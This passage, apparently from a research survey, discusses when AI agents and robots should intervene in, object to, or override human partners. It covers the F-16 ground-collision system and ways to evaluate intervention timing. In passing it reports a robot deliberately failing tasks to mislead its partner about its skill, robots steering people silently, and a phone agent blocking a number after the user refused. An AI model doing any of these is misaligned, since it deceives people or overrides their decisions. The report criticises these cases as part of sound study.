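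The first study compared styles of intervention. The robot followed a simple fixed rule for when to intervene, and gave way if the person kept choosing the same move. Among the 29 people in the analysis, scores were highest when the robot took control and lowest when it gave no help. But most people's least favorite robot was the one that took control, and their favorite was the one that blocked a move and explained why. Explanations didn't significantly improve scores, but this is weak evidence that they don't help. Natarajan and colleagues calculated that the test had a power of only 0.37, so it would miss a real effect of the size they observed about 63% of the time. The game was also simple enough that people may not have needed explanations.

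The second study compared Bayes-POMCP with the fixed rule and with a version designed to make the team fail. The analysis covered 25 new participants. Bayes-POMCP scored significantly higher than both alternatives, people trusted it more, and 68% preferred it. But it also plans further ahead than the fixed rule, so some of its lead may not come from predicting compliance. Only the simulations isolated the effect of the compliance model. In them, Bayes-POMCP outperformed the same kind of search without a model of the person, especially with unskilled users.

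More recent work relies less on a single number to describe how a partner responds. The *NestRL* agent from 2026, for example, learned by playing with simulated partners that adapted to it.

### Steering by motion or stating the objection

Steering a partner by motion is quick and works for a robot that can't speak. At the table it changed many people's choices without a detectable loss of trust, and anyone who kept to their choice got the bottle they wanted. The main objection is that a robot relying on adaptability will overrule an easygoing person who is right and give in to a stubborn one who is wrong, because adaptability measures how willing someone is to switch, not whether they are mistaken.

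This does little harm if the robot always ranks the goals correctly, as Nikolaidis and colleagues assume. Suppose instead that it is right with probability q, and that leading the person to the wrong bottle loses 1. The expected gain from changing their mind is then:

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

If q is 0.7, the gain is 0.4. One step of disagreement with a stubborn person is then worthwhile, but two are not, and persisting over any distance is worthwhile only when α is above 0.8. If q is below 0.66, the penalty for even one clear step of disagreement exceeds the possible gain. The robot should also lower its confidence when its partner keeps disagreeing, since the partner may have information it lacks. But in the two-bottle model, someone who keeps pushing left just looks stubborn, even if they are doing so because they have emptied the other bottle.

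The person can see that the arm is moving right, but not why. They should push harder if the robot misread the joystick, stop the arm if the robot is faulty, and reconsider if it has a good reason. If the robot says "The left bottle is too heavy for this arm," the person knows its reason and can reply that the bottle is empty.

A rough calculation shows how much that answer can be worth. Suppose q is 0.7, stating the objection carries the same penalty as one step of disagreement, and the person always picks the better bottle once they know the reason. These assumptions favor speaking. The person switches only in the 70% of cases where the robot is right, so speaking is worth 0.7 − 0.32 = 0.38. Steering someone who always gives way is worth 0.4 − 0.32 = 0.08, because it also leads them to the wrong bottle 30% of the time.

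People may misunderstand an explanation, disbelieve it or get tired of hearing it. Neither table-clearing study included a robot that could speak, and the frozen-lake study found only that people liked explanations. The case for open objection therefore rests more on argument than on measured performance, but the argument is strong when the robot might be wrong, as it nearly always might be. An agent that already communicates in text has even less excuse to work around its partner silently.

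Deliberate failure is harder to defend than steering because it gives the person false evidence. To correct a partner's overestimate of its skill with glasses, the robot drops bottles it could easily carry, which makes the partner underestimate its skill with bottles. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single level of trust may be too simple. If the robot estimated trust in each ability separately, it could teach its partner only about its skill with glasses.

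### An override in service: the F-16

Explaining takes time, and a pilot who is diving toward the ground may have none. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, was designed for this situation. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the U.S. Air Force, describes how it works:

1. The system predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude.
2. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain.
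3. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to avoid it.
4. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and climbs at 5 G, or five times the force of gravity.
5. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, it returns control to the pilot.

In one case, a student pilot passed out during a turn of more than 8 G. The aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet and was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when the system pulled it out of the dive.

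The system has three ranked priorities. First, it must do no harm, so it can't exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. Second, it must not interfere with normal flying, which for a fighter includes low-level missions and close formations. Its third priority is to prevent collisions.

This order makes sense even for a system that exists to prevent collisions because, as the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains, pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering. To use invented figures, a system that could prevent 98% of crashes but is on for only half of flights prevents 49% of them, fewer than a system that could prevent 80% and is always on. Needless climbs can also endanger a pilot by distracting or disorienting them. A simple comparison of losses leaves out both effects, so it would have the system act much earlier. If a crash is 10,000 times as bad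 as a needless climb, the system would take over whenever the chance of a crash exceeds about 0.01%, which might happen repeatedly when a pilot flies low through mountains.

The designers made the system wait to take control until what NASA calls "the last possible moment". This gives an alert pilot as much time as possible to pull up, and a pilot who hasn't done so by then is very likely to be in trouble. Waiting works only because the system can still prevent the crash that late, with a maneuver its developers have tested thoroughly. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure.

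The do-no-harm rule also requires the system to shut itself off if it can't verify its own data. For example, if it can't confirm which way up the aircraft is, its attempt to climb might become a dive. The pilot can also override the system, according to Defence Blog.

### How well the system has worked

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, perhaps because the company updated its page later. The FAA project reports that F-16s have had no ground-collision accidents in more than eight years with the system. However, only about two-thirds of F-16s had it when Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* was published.

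It can be hard to say what counts as a save. Popular Science describes three incidents involving the F-22, which has a simpler version of the system. In this version, the pilot sets a minimum altitude. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts one. In one of the disputed cases, the pilot recovered the aircraft after hearing an alert, so the system never took control. A count of saves also leaves out how often the system took over from pilots who didn't need help.

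Auto GCAS depends on the aircraft's own instruments. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) describes an F-16 that lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after taking off in South Korea. The fault disabled the navigation system and Auto GCAS within about half a minute, and gave the pilot false readings in thick cloud. The pilot became disoriented and ejected safely before the crash. Disorientation is one of the main dangers Auto GCAS guards against, but the fault that caused it had also disabled the system.

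The Air Force still uses the system, and the Navy plans to install it on two more types of aircraft, as Aviation Week reports.

### Conditions that justify an override

The F-16 case suggests some conditions for overriding a partner. The table applies them to the heavy bottle and to a coding agent whose user has told it to delete a branch containing a colleague's unfinished work:

| Condition | F-16 near the ground | Heavy bottle | Branch with unfinished work |
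|---|---|---|---|
| The harm would be severe and permanent | Yes | No, the lift just fails | Only if no other copy exists |
| The agent has strong evidence and can check it | Yes, while its instruments work | Yes, if it knows the weight | Yes, from the branch's history |
| The partner would not want the result | Almost certainly | Probably | Unclear, since the colleague may have agreed |
| The partner can't respond in time | Yes | No | No, the deletion can wait |
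| A brief, tested action prevents the harm | Yes | None needed | Yes, holding off the deletion |
| The partner knows about the override in advance | Yes | Only if someone tells them | Only if someone tells them |

The cases differ most on the condition about time. In the bottle and branch cases, the agent has time to state its objection and wait for an answer, so it has little reason to override its partner. The F-16's system warns the pilot first and acts only if the pilot doesn't respond.

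The condition about what the partner wants matters nearly as much. A pilot who has passed out has not chosen to hit the ground, so the system is making a decision the pilot cannot make. Its record is therefore little evidence about overriding someone who is alert, has heard the objection and still disagrees. In the frozen-lake game, taking control from alert people raised scores, but it was the option most of them liked least.

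Even when an alert partner is about to cause a dead end, such as the Mars rover's flat battery, the agent should usually do no more than block the action until someone can review it. A coding agent can do even less by refusing to delete the branch, which leaves the decision with the user, who can still delete it by hand. If the agent also moved the branch out of the user's reach, it would be overriding the user and would need to meet the conditions in the table.

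## Testing whether the agent steps in at the right moments

A coding agent that refuses to delete a branch helps its user only if someone still needs the work in it. An agent that refused every deletion would prevent every bad deletion but be nearly useless. A test therefore needs tasks in which the agent should not intervene, as well as tasks in which it should ask, object or take over.

### Deciding what was needed

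Before the test, the designer should decide for every task whether the agent needs to step in, and by what point. Matched pairs of tasks make this easier. For example, both versions of a task might ask the agent to delete a branch. In one, the branch holds the only copy of a colleague's unfinished work, so the agent should stop. In the other, the colleague has already merged the work, so the agent should delete the branch.

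A test should judge the agent's decision to step in by what the agent could have known at the time. If the agent can't tell whether the colleague has finished, asking is reasonable even if the answer turns out to be yes. Zhang and colleagues scored questions by how well the information available at that moment justified them. If the designer can't say in advance whether help would matter, they can find out by replaying the same situation with and without it, as Jiang and colleagues did with their exploring robot.

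The basic measures are how many needed interventions the agent missed and how many needless ones it made. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that operate a phone, counts acting after the user has refused as a separate error. In one run, the agent saw a plausible message from a contact with a new number and asked whether it should act. The user said no, but the agent marked the sender as spam and blocked the number anyway. A designer who counted only the agent's questions might miss this error.

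The quality of an agent's messages should be scored separately from its timing. Otherwise, well-written messages could hide a talkative agent's bad timing. *ProACT* (2026), which tests an agent that joins group conversations, scores whether the agent was right to speak or stay silent, and rates message quality only in cases that called for a message.

### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 tasks, 20 of which need a question. When an agent guesses instead of asking, the user notices the mistake and repairs it, so both agents end up with 90 tasks done correctly. (All the figures are invented.)

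| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks correct in the end | 90 | 90 |
| Needed questions asked | 18 | 12 |
| Needed questions missed | 2 | 8 |
| Needless questions | 30 | 4 |

If each question takes a minute of the user's time and each repair takes r minutes, the totals are:

Agent A: 48 + 2r

Agent B: 16 + 8r

The agents tie when r is about 5.3. If a repair takes 3 minutes, B is better, with a total of 40 minutes to A's 54. If it takes 15 minutes, A is better, with 78 minutes to B's 136.

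B scores higher than A on two common accuracy measures. It is right about whether to ask in 88 tasks, compared with 68 for A, and its F1 score is 0.67, compared with 0.53. F1 combines the share of an agent's questions that were needed with the share of needed questions it asked. Both scores stay the same however long a repair takes, so a designer can't use them to choose between the agents.

A designer who doesn't know what penalties to use can still report the point at which the choice changes. Zhang and colleagues subtract three points, on a 100-point scale, for each unit of the user's attention. They call that figure illustrative and also report a break-even value that doesn't depend on it. Like LookOut, *PRISM* (2026) builds the penalties into the agent, but it estimates separately whether the user needs help and whether they would accept it.

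### Measuring the rest of the partnership

An automatic check of task success can disagree with the person the agent was serving. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The automatic check compared the final database with the expected one. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. People may have missed errors in some of the conversations that failed the check, so a designer should report both measures.

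The comparison should include the person alone and the agent alone. An agent that steps in at better moments than another agent may still be worse than no agent. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

Effort includes the time people spend watching the agent, as well as their commands, answers and repairs. Sense of control and overall preference need separate questions, because people in the robot feeding study preferred the method that left them feeling less in control. Trust ratings are useful mainly when compared with the agent's reliability. A high rating is a bad sign if people trust a faulty agent as much as a good one.

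The designer should then change the partner until the agent's partner model is wrong:

| Change to the partner | Failure to look for |
|---|---|
| Wants something that isn't on the agent's list of goals | The agent confidently helps with a listed goal |
| Tires faster than the model assumes | The agent keeps handing over control |
| Doesn't notice messages | The agent repeats itself or waits indefinitely |
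| Sometimes answers wrongly | The agent obeys without checking before a permanent step |
| Disagrees because of something only they know | The agent treats them as stubborn |
| Has stopped checking the agent's work | Mistakes that the partner used to catch now get through |

It helps to change one thing about the partner at a time, increase the change gradually, and compare the agent with a simple fixed rule. Costen and colleagues did this with the fatigue rate in their drone simulations. An agent that beats the rule with the expected partner but does worse than the rule after a small change is probably not ready for real users.

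### When people stepped in on a web agent

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses labels taken from real behavior. Twenty people, aged 20 to 30, each did 20 tasks on live websites with an agent running on GPT-4o. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and each person chose the other ten. The agent showed each action before taking it, and the person could pause it or take over at any time.

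On the shared tasks, people took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps themselves. On the tasks they had chosen, they took 0.9 of 7.0. (The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human actions, which doesn't fit these averages, since over 400 tasks they imply about 500.)

People stepped in when the agent made a mistake, got stuck repeating itself, or went against a preference, which they had sometimes not mentioned. Other interventions had more to do with the website, as when the agent couldn't get past a captcha or operate a menu. Some people took over early to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo, especially if they had already had to restart the task.

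Guo and colleagues grouped the participants by how often they stepped in, how much they did, how late they did it, and whether they gave control back:

| Group | Typical behavior |
|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely steps in |
| Takeover | Steps in rarely and late, then usually finishes the task alone |
| Hands-on | Steps in often and alternates with the agent |
| Collaborative | Steps in selectively and earlier, then gives control back |

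The differences between the groups are useful to a designer, but the researchers set the clustering algorithm to produce four groups, so that number isn't a finding. With 20 people, the groups average only five members.

### The timing score

The researchers then trained models to predict, before each agent action, whether the person would step in. Along with ordinary accuracy, they used a Perfect Timing Score for each real intervention:

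Score = σ(I − 0.2 × Σ d²) / σ(1), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

I is 1 if the model predicted the intervention at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise. Each d is the number of steps between the intervention and an earlier false alarm. A correct prediction with no false alarms scores 1. If the model also raised a false alarm three steps earlier, the score falls to 0.42.

A model that never predicts an intervention should score 0.5/0.73, or about 0.68, under the formula as printed, because it has I = 0 and no false alarms. That would beat every model in the study, but its reported score is 0, so the researchers apparently scored missed interventions by some other rule. The formula also ignores false alarms in tasks where the person never stepped in.

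*Semantic-Aware Interruption Detection in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) studies when a voice assistant should stop talking because the user has interrupted. Its score, measured in units of time, adds one penalty if the assistant stops for a mere listening noise, such as "mm-hm", and another for the unwanted speech the user hears if it talks through a real interruption. A missed interruption therefore worsens the score even when there are no false alarms.

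The web-agent test had 251 steps, and people stepped in at 37 of them. The published rates imply these counts:

| Model | Interventions predicted | False alarms | Accuracy | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 |
| Always ask | 37 | 214 | 14.7% | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 74.1% | 0.147 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 | 68.1% | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 | 68.1% | 0.262 |
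| Gemma 27B, fine-tuned on the data | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.303 |

Guo and colleagues report that fine-tuning improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. Gemma's accuracy rose from 23.9% to 85.3%, but never predicting an intervention would have produced the same gain. Before fine-tuning, Gemma predicted an intervention at almost every step, so most of the improvement came from predicting fewer. The fine-tuned version still missed 29 of the 37 interventions, and its lead over Claude in the timing score is too small to be meaningful with so few cases.

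The fine-tuned model asks 16 times and catches eight of the moments when a question was needed, so it is better than never asking if missing such a moment is more than twice as bad as asking a question. Gemini is the better choice if a miss is more than about 7.4 times as bad. This comparison assumes that questions were needed only at the 37 interventions. The models are also old, and newer ones may do better.

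The hands-off group wasn't in this test because its members never stepped in. Leaving them out makes sense for training a predictor of interventions, but needless questions may annoy these users most.

### Trying it with users

Guo and colleagues built the predictions into a browser extension called PlowPilot, which asks for input only when it expects the person to step in. They invited the original 20 participants back, four of whom came, and recruited 12 new people. Across six questions, average ratings were 36.8% better than the original participants' ratings of the earlier agent. Agreement that the agent made the task faster rose from 4.05 to 5.25 out of 7.

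This is encouraging but weak evidence. The earlier ratings came from a different session and mostly from different people, so there was no concurrent control group. Guo and colleagues attribute the whole gain to predicting interventions, since the agent doing the work was unchanged, but the new version also freed people from watching every step. A better control would be an agent that asks just as often but at random moments. If people liked it equally well, the benefit would come from fewer interruptions, not their timing.

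### Why a takeover is an imperfect label

People can only react to what they have seen, so they often step in after the best moment for a question has passed. Some participants didn't think to specify a brand of toothpaste until the agent's actions went against their preference. Suppose such a user takes over at step 8, when the wrong brand is in the basket. The agent should have asked at step 3, before comparing products. But a question at step 3 would get a timing score of about 0.01, because it counts as a false alarm five steps from the target.

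A takeover also doesn't always call for a question. When a captcha appears, the agent has to hand over control, so asking what the user wants would waste time. Some people take over because they can do the last step faster themselves, even though the agent would have done it correctly.

The absence of a takeover is even harder to interpret. The person may have been satisfied, but they may also have missed a mistake, given up, or decided the mistake wasn't worth correcting. A model trained on these labels learns to treat unnoticed mistakes as moments when it should carry on. The labels also depend on the agent people were watching, and many takeovers from a GPT-4o agent would be unnecessary with a better one.

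Takeovers are still good evidence of where people felt they needed to act. To find out when the agent should have asked, researchers could show participants a recording and have them mark the first step where they would have welcomed a question. They could also rerun the task with the missing information supplied at different steps, as Gulati and colleagues did, and see when the information stops helping.

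### Fixed or adaptive autonomy

The CHI 2024 paper *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* compared overall styles of stepping in. Fifty people played a game that involved sorting deliveries in an office with a simulated robot. Only the person could pick up documents, and only the robot could pick up their labels. The person could see only what was in front of them, so they sometimes missed the doorbell that announced a new delivery.

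Ten people worked with each of five robots for three trials of eight minutes. Four robots had a fixed level of autonomy. When a problem or a more urgent task came up, one did nothing, one asked what to do, one suggested an action and waited, and one acted and told the person. The fifth robot changed its level with the situation. For example, it asked before bringing a label only if it wasn't confident about the color. It answered the doorbell on its own, but only made suggestions about what the person should do.

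| Robot | Average reward | Average commands from the person | Rated intelligence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 206 | 30 | 2.1 |
| Low (asks) | 197 | 31 | 2.1 |
| Moderate (suggests) | 203 | 19 | 2.6 |
| High (acts) | 211 | 16 | 2.6 |
| Adaptive | 220 | 17.5 | 3.6 |

The paper says performance was best with the adaptive robot, but no difference in reward was significant. The standard deviations were between 31 and 37, so the adaptive robot's lead of 9 points over the high-autonomy one could easily be due to chance. A study would need roughly 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. In rated intelligence, the adaptive robot differed significantly only from the one with no autonomy. People also rated the adaptive robot slightly less capable than the robot that made suggestions (3.9 compared with 4.5).

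The behavioral results are clearer. The adaptive and high-autonomy robots accepted significantly more deliveries than the others. People responded to only 27% of the low-autonomy robot's 2,181 messages, partly because they were busy and had to switch from the keyboard to the mouse to reply. Many also disliked suggestions that they change what they were doing, even when the change would have divided the work better.

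The reward did not reflect some of the robots' mistakes. When the high-autonomy robot brought a label of the wrong color, people usually sent it back or found a document that matched. The team lost little only because the person changed their plan. An evaluation that counts only completed work would not measure this effort.

Jiang and colleagues later tested robot alerts outdoors and found significant differences with only 20 people. Each person used every version of the robot, so differences between people mattered less than in the office game. But the study compared ways of timing alerts, and provides little evidence about how much autonomy a robot should have between alerts.

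### What researchers measure and what they leave out

Small samples are normal in this field. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024. Forty-one had fewer than two participants, which usually means there was no formal user study. The rest had a median of 10 participants. Some of these small studies used surgeons or other experts, who are hard to recruit, but a study of ten people can't reliably detect a modest difference in trust or effort.

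The most common measure in these papers was the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. Researchers also often measured completion time, success, effort and how closely the robot followed a path. Many invented measures for their own task, and the field has few shared benchmarks, which makes methods hard to compare. Most experiments lasted less than an hour, so they could miss people gradually changing their habits to suit the robot. For example, a robot that makes good coffee but bad tea might do well in a short study, even if its owner would stop drinking tea after several months with it.

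Moghaddam and Alipour looked at a broader set of 50 works on AI systems that adapt to people:

| Feature | Works out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Models uncertainty about the person | 10 |
| Observes more than one episode | 11 |
| Person and AI adapt to each other | 7 |
| Neither adapts | 23 |
| Learns when or how to intervene | 9 |

They chose the works to cover many kinds of mechanism, so these numbers are not estimates for the whole field. Hagenow and colleagues searched only three publication venues and left out the main conference on human–robot interaction, where user studies may be larger. Even so, both reviews indicate that researchers rarely follow the same person and agent long enough to see whether the person learns, becomes careless or starts working around the agent.

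Moghaddam and Alipour propose a benchmark in which the same partners work together over repeated sessions. Each session would compare the team's performance with that of the better partner working alone, and track whether people rely on the agent when it is right and reject its advice when it is wrong. Running these sessions would be expensive, which is one reason researchers use simulated partners.

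### How simulated partners mislead

A language model that plays the user can take part in thousands of tests overnight. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 of these simulated users with people, using the same agent and tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

The simulated users were too helpful. A real customer might say only that they need to return something, while a simulated one gives their name, email address and order number at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and it was polite about three times as often. This matters especially when testing when agents ask questions, because a user who volunteers everything makes a careful agent's questions look needless and an agent that never asks look better than it is.

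The choice of simulated user can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the same agent succeeded on 67.0% of shopping tasks with one simulated user and 75.9% with another. They then tested the agent with people on 18 of the tasks. With people in the United States, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five simulated attempts, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five. Part of this pattern is probably chance, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time.

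An average success rate can also hide poor results for some groups of users. Seshadri and colleagues found a success rate of 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The simulated users' results were also further from those of AAVE speakers, so testing with simulated users would probably have missed much of the problem.

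Training user simulators on real conversations can help, but not in every case. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained small assistants against different simulated users and had 283 people compare them. When the simulator was a model that had only been told to play a user, people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time, which was not a detectable difference. That rate rose to 58% when the simulator had been fine-tuned on real users' messages.

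In the customer-service tests, however, four simulators trained specifically to behave like users resembled people less than the best general models did. Zhou and colleagues think the four simulators had trouble following the detailed instructions for playing a customer. In a small trial, asking a general model to behave more like a person made some features more realistic but lowered the overall resemblance score from 70.9 to 64.6.

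An easy first check is to test the agent with simulators it has never trained with. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse with the simulator based on real messages, while the assistant trained with that simulator also did well with the role-playing ones. Consistent results across simulators aren't enough, though, because the simulators may all be too cooperative in the same way.

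A smaller test with people is a stronger check on simulated results. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then repeating a sample of the tasks with people. The sample should cover every subject area and include easy and hard cases. Researchers should report whether the agents keep the same ranking. If they use human conversations to improve the simulator, they need different conversations to test it. For an agent that decides when to step in, researchers should also compare how often people and simulators volunteer the missing fact, ignore a question, answer it wrongly or fail to notice a mistake. These rates affect how many missed and needless questions are counted in the test.
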